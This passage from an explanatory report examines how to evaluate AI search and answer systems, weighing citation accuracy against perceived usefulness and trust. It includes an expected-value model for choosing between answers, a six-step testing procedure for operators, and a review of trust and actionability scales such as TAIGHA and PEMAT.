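| Citation recall | 58.7% | 67.6% | 68.7% | 11.1% |
| Overlap with the cited text (BLEU) | 44.1 | 30.0 | 22.3 | 28.6 |

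Engines whose answers seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96 between perceived utility and citation precision. YouChat's answers seemed the most helpful, but citations fully supported only about one in nine of its sentences.

Liu and colleagues think the reason is copying. A page almost always supports a sentence copied from it, but the sentence may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. Its citations were accurate but its answer was of little use, so the annotators had good reason to mark it down. Bing Chat had the highest score on BLEU, a measure of shared wording, and also the best precision. The explanation works less well for Perplexity, which copied least but had the second-best precision.

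The correlation is also weaker evidence than the thousands of rated answers might suggest, because it compares only four averages, one per engine. Readers can reproduce it from the figures in the table. With four points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to almost −1.

In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) controlled the comparison better by having GPT-4 write several versions of an answer from the same quotations. One version joined the quotations together, another paraphrased them, a third condensed them and drew conclusions, and a fourth added further information. Annotators generally found the answers more useful the further they moved from the quotations. For a question about whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoted version listed facts about each film and director and left the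 reader to work out the answer. The condensed version began with "No" and gave the two nationalities, which was more useful to the reader and still supported by the sources.

In all these versions, 95% to 100% of the citations supported at least one claim in their sentence. Systems that found sources after writing the answer did much worse. In August and September 2024, citations fully supported only 15.0% of the sentences from Google's Gemini, which worked this way at least some of the time. Annotators found its answers about as useful as the condensed ones, although the reported gap implies that citations fully supported over 75% of the condensed sentences. Helpful answers can therefore have good citations if the system chooses its evidence before it writes, but operators can't tell from usefulness ratings whether their system does so. Readers can find out by checking the citations, but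 some of the freer versions took up to three times as long to check as the quoted one.

Newer audits have updated the figures for support but did not measure how useful people found the answers. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, August 2025) tested nine AI search and "deep research" systems on 303 questions. Deep research systems run many searches and write a long report. GPT-5's deep research mode listed about 18 sources per report, and 12.5% of its relevant statements had no support in any of them. YouChat's listed about 57 sources, but 74.6% of its relevant statements were unsupported, so a long list of sources did not guarantee support. GPT-5's reports were better supported but still gave only one side of the argument on 54.7% of the debate questions.

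These percentages are less certain than their decimal places suggest. GPT-5 was the default judge and also the model behind the best-supported reports. The automated verdicts on support correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62). Some results are also hard to reconcile. In Perplexity's deep research reports, 97.5% of the relevant statements had no support from any listed source, yet 58.0% of the citations were judged to support their statements. Both figures could be right if most of the good citations were attached to statements classed as irrelevant, such as introductions, but that seems unlikely.

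### When the more actionable answer is the better choice

In a survey of 200 people, Worledge and colleagues found that users preferred search engines for high-stakes questions and chatbots for lower-stakes research. A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to choose a less accurate answer that is easier to act on.

Answer A is right 90% of the time, but only 40% of readers act on it, because it doesn't make the next step clear. Answer B is right 75% of the time, and 90% of readers act on it. (These numbers are invented.) A right action gains 1, a wrong action loses L, and doing nothing changes nothing. Readers can't tell when an answer is wrong, so they act on right and wrong answers equally often. The average value per reader is:

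A = 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.1L) = 0.36 − 0.04L

B = 0.9 × (0.75 − 0.25L) = 0.675 − 0.225L

B is better when:

0.675 − 0.225L > 0.36 − 0.04L

0.315 > 0.185L

L < 1.70

If a wrong action does as much harm as a right one does good, B has a net benefit of 0.45 per reader and A only 0.32. If a wrong action does five times as much harm, the net benefit is 0.16 for A and −0.45 for B, so readers would be better off without B.

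People who do nothing can also lose something. If each of them loses 1, perhaps through a fine for an expired permit, B remains better until L reaches about 4.4, because 60% of A's readers do nothing, compared with 10% of B's.

The calculation can be a reason to choose B, but not to believe that B is more accurate. B is right 75% of the time, however much is lost when it is wrong. A reader who assumes it is right 90% of the time because it is so helpful won't know when to stop relying on it. Acting on an answer that is right 90% of the time is worthwhile on average as long as a mistake loses less than nine times what a correct answer gains. For B, the limit is three times. If a correct answer gains 1 and a mistake loses 5, this reader expects to gain 0.4 on average from each action but actually loses 0.5.

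B's advantage also depends entirely on some readers not acting on A. A reader who would act on either answer does better with A, however much harm a mistake does. An operator that has both systems should therefore try to make A clearer before settling for B. If better instructions raised the share of readers who act on A from 40% to 75%, A would match B even if mistakes did no harm, and beat it if they did any.

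### A procedure for testing both

An operator can estimate the numbers in this calculation for its own systems in six steps.

1. Sample real questions, in proportion to how often users ask them. Results can vary a great deal with the sample. In the study by Liu and colleagues, citations fully supported 63.4% of sentences for Google queries with short answers, but 44.3% for essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Count refusals separately, because a system that declines difficult questions can look more accurate on the rest. NeevaAI gave no answer to 22.7% of the questions.
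2. Have people who don't rate style check the answers claim by claim. Give them each claim as a bare sentence, so that layout and tone can't influence them. For a permit deadline, they should consult the council's current rules even if the answer cites another page. Before anyone sees the answers, list what a complete answer must contain, so that omissions count too.
3. Write an accurate and an inaccurate version of each answer, and present each in a plain and a polished form. Use mistakes that the system really makes. Show each reader only one of the four versions, chosen at random.
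4. Ask about trust, usefulness and intended action separately. For example: "How likely is it that this deadline is correct?", "How helpful is this answer?" and "Would you act on it without checking?" If readers answer the question about trust as a percentage, testers can also calculate calibration error and AUC.
5. Report trust in wrong answers separately from trust in right ones.
6. Set a minimum reliability according to the stakes, then compare usefulness among the systems that reach it.

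Style control can't replace the second step, because it doesn't check any facts.

A language model can save time on that step by splitting answers into claims, but people need to check its work. Xu and colleagues had two annotators review the 1,379 claims a model had extracted from 100 AI Overviews. Only 24 were faulty, but the model had left out 273 facts, which nobody would have checked without that review. The model's verdicts on whether the cited pages supported a claim matched human verdicts in 98 of 100 cases. However, the annotators worked from the references the model had matched to each claim, so they may have missed support elsewhere.

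A low error rate per claim can still mean that many answers contain an error. The Overviews that Xu and colleagues could check averaged about 13 claims each, and 11% of all claims were unsupported. If unsupported claims occurred independently, only about 22% of Overviews would have none. The real share is probably higher, since errors tend to cluster. Because readers act on an answer as a whole, testers should also report how many answers contain an error that could change what the reader does. In the parking answer, a wrong deadline matters more than several correct background facts.

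For the minimum reliability, the same gains and losses give a starting point. If an answer is right with probability p, acting on it pays on average when:

p − (1 − p) × L > 0, or p > L ÷ (1 + L)

The minimum is 50% if a mistake does as much harm as a right action does good, 75% if it does three times as much and 90% if it does nine times as much. Above the minimum, acting is better than doing nothing, but a system that passes is not necessarily the best choice. If L is 2, the minimum is 67% and both A and B pass. More readers act on B, but A is worth more (0.28 against 0.225). An operator can avoid choosing B by setting a stricter minimum or by calculating the full value of each system that passes.

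The sample must also be large enough to show that a system passes. If the system answers 93 of 100 questions correctly, its true reliability could plausibly be from 86% to 97%, so the test doesn't establish that it reaches 90%. If it answers 930 of 1,000 correctly, the range is 91% to 94%, so the test does establish that it reaches 90%.

### A worked example

Suppose four groups of 100 residents each read one version of the parking answer and rate from 1 to 7 how much they trust the deadline. These are their (invented) average ratings:

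| | Plain | Polished | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (14 days) | 4.6 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Inaccurate (30 days) | 3.8 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Average | 4.2 | 5.3 | |

Effect of accuracy = 5.0 − 4.5 = 0.5

Effect of presentation = 5.3 − 4.2 = 1.1

Interaction = (5.4 − 5.2) − (4.6 − 3.8) = −0.6

Polish raised trust about twice as much as accuracy did. It also reduced the effect of accuracy on trust, which is why the interaction was not zero. Readers of the plain versions trusted the right deadline 0.8 points more than the wrong one, but readers of the polished versions trusted it only 0.2 points more.

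Residents also trusted the polished wrong answer more than the plain right one (5.2 against 4.6), as the strong form of the claim predicts. Someone who saw only that residents trusted right answers more overall might miss this.

Average trust can be higher for the less accurate system. If these ratings held for all its answers, a plain system that was right 90% of the time would average 4.52, while a polished one that was right 60% of the time would average 5.32. Reporting trust in wrong answers separately shows that people trust the polished system's errors more, rating them 5.2 compared with 3.8 for the plain system's.

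The interaction is harder to measure precisely than the two main effects. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 0.15 for the effects of accuracy and presentation but 0.30 for the interaction, so an interaction of −0.6 is only just distinguishable from chance. Measuring it as precisely as the main effects would take four times as many residents, or 400 per version. Testers also need many questions with different kinds of error, because readers might notice a wrong fee more easily than a wrong deadline.

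### Instruments for trust and actionability

Many studies measure trust with a single question that the researchers wrote themselves. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) offer an alternative for health advice in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*. TAIGHA has five statements about trust and five about distrust, which people rate from 1 to 5 after reading a particular piece of advice. The short version has two of each:

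| Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|
| I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice. | I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks. |
| I believe the AI's advice will help me make good health decisions. | I feel tense about taking the AI's advice into account. |

GPT-4.1 drafted 60 statements, an automated procedure reduced them to 28, and ratings by ten experts reduced those to ten. The researchers then tested the resulting scale, TAIGHA, on 385 people in the UK. Each person read a description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. They then read advice from OpenAI's o3 model and chose again. In the 146 cases where the advice differed from the person's first choice, the correlation between trust scores and switching to the AI's recommendation was 0.35, so trust accounted for only about 12% of the variation in switching. A widely used general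 scale for trust in automated systems had a correlation of 0.24, but both figures are uncertain enough that TAIGHA's advantage could be due to chance.

TAIGHA is suitable for comparing how much people trust different presentations of the same advice, but it does not fully separate trust from usefulness. Someone could agree that advice "will help me make good health decisions" because it is well organised, or because they think it is true. Kopka and colleagues define trust as willingness to follow advice that one expects to help, which is broader than believing that a statement is correct. Their main results pool all the advice, so they don't show whether scores fall when the advice is wrong. An evaluation that uses the scale should also ask how likely a specific claim is to be true, and record what people do.

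Health researchers often measure clarity and actionability with the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), developed by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Raters, not patients, decide whether a text meets each item on a checklist. According to *The Value of Web-Based Patient Education Materials on Transarterial Chemoembolization*, the score is the percentage of applicable items that the text meets. The version for printed material has 17 items on understandability, which is how well people can process and explain the main message, and seven on actionability, which is how well they can identify what to do.

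A score above 70% usually counts as good, but *Decision Support Tools for Coronary Artery Calcium Scoring in the Primary Prevention* notes that this threshold has no empirical basis. It is also a crude cut-off for actionability. If all seven items apply, a text passes with five (71%) but fails with four (57%), so two raters who disagree about a single item can reach opposite verdicts. Testers should report the score and how often the raters disagreed before agreeing on it.

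Researchers already use PEMAT to score AI answers. In *Comparative analysis of the effectiveness of microsoft copilot artificial intelligence chatbot*, two urologists scored 20 answers about infertility from Copilot and 20 from Google without knowing the source, then resolved their differences. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Generative AI for the Creation of Patient Education* used a Chinese version of PEMAT to assess materials on heart disease. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a scale's items agree, was 0.802 for understandability but only 0.615 for actionability. Most of this difference is probably because understandability has 16 items and actionability has seven. By a standard formula, 16 actionability items of the same quality would have an alpha of about 0.79.

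PEMAT measures how well a text communicates, so changing the deadline in the parking answer from 14 days to 30 wouldn't affect its scores. It therefore can't replace a fact-check, but it is useful for the third step of the procedure. If the accurate and inaccurate versions of an answer get the same PEMAT scores, and the polished versions score higher than the plain ones, the four versions probably differ as intended.

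### Design faults and their signs

A common mistake is to treat grounding as truth, as when a report calls answers "accurate" after comparing them only with the pages they cited. Liu and colleagues avoid this by stating that verifiability is not factuality. Sources can be wrong or disagree with each other. According to The Decoder, an AI Overview said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987, but it opened in 1986. The Overview drew on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that contained conflicting information. A checker who found 1987 on one of those pages could have marked the claim as supported.

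Some experiments give participants only correct answers, as Wu and colleagues did for factual claims. Every increase in agreement then looks like an improvement, and someone who accepts everything gets a perfect score. Readers can spot this flaw when the results include one figure for agreement or reliance and no separate figure for wrong answers.

Unusually hard questions make a system look less reliable than it is in everyday use. Readers can often identify such questions from the researchers' description of how they chose them. The Decoder reports that SimpleQA, which Oumi used to test AI Overviews, contains questions that at least one AI model got wrong in an initial screening. Kim and colleagues also deliberately chose hard questions for their experiment on links and explanations. Another sign of unusually hard questions is that people without help do worse than they would by guessing.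 Hard questions are still useful for finding weaknesses and can give a fair comparison between systems, but an operator shouldn't use the error rate on them to set a minimum reliability for ordinary questions.

A large number of ratings can come from only a few people. In Łajewska and Balog's experiment, six workers supplied most of the judgments. The kind of sample a study needs depends on its claim. A claim about readers needs many readers, a claim about errors needs many different errors, and a claim about search engines in general needs more than the four that Liu and colleagues compared. If a study reports only the total number of ratings, or treats several ratings by one person as if they came from different people, its results are less certain than they appear.

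In many experiments, participants face no consequences for accepting a wrong answer, because the scenario is imagined and their payment doesn't depend on their decisions. They may check less than they would when making a decision of their own, which exaggerates overreliance, or they may say they would follow advice that they would hesitate to act on in real life. Kopka and colleagues used imagined symptoms because asking acutely ill people to consult an AI and fill in questionnaires would have raised ethical concerns. A council can study real decisions more easily. It can invite residents who are about to renew a permit to use the system, record whether they open the official rules before acting, and correct any wrong deadline before it leads to a fine.
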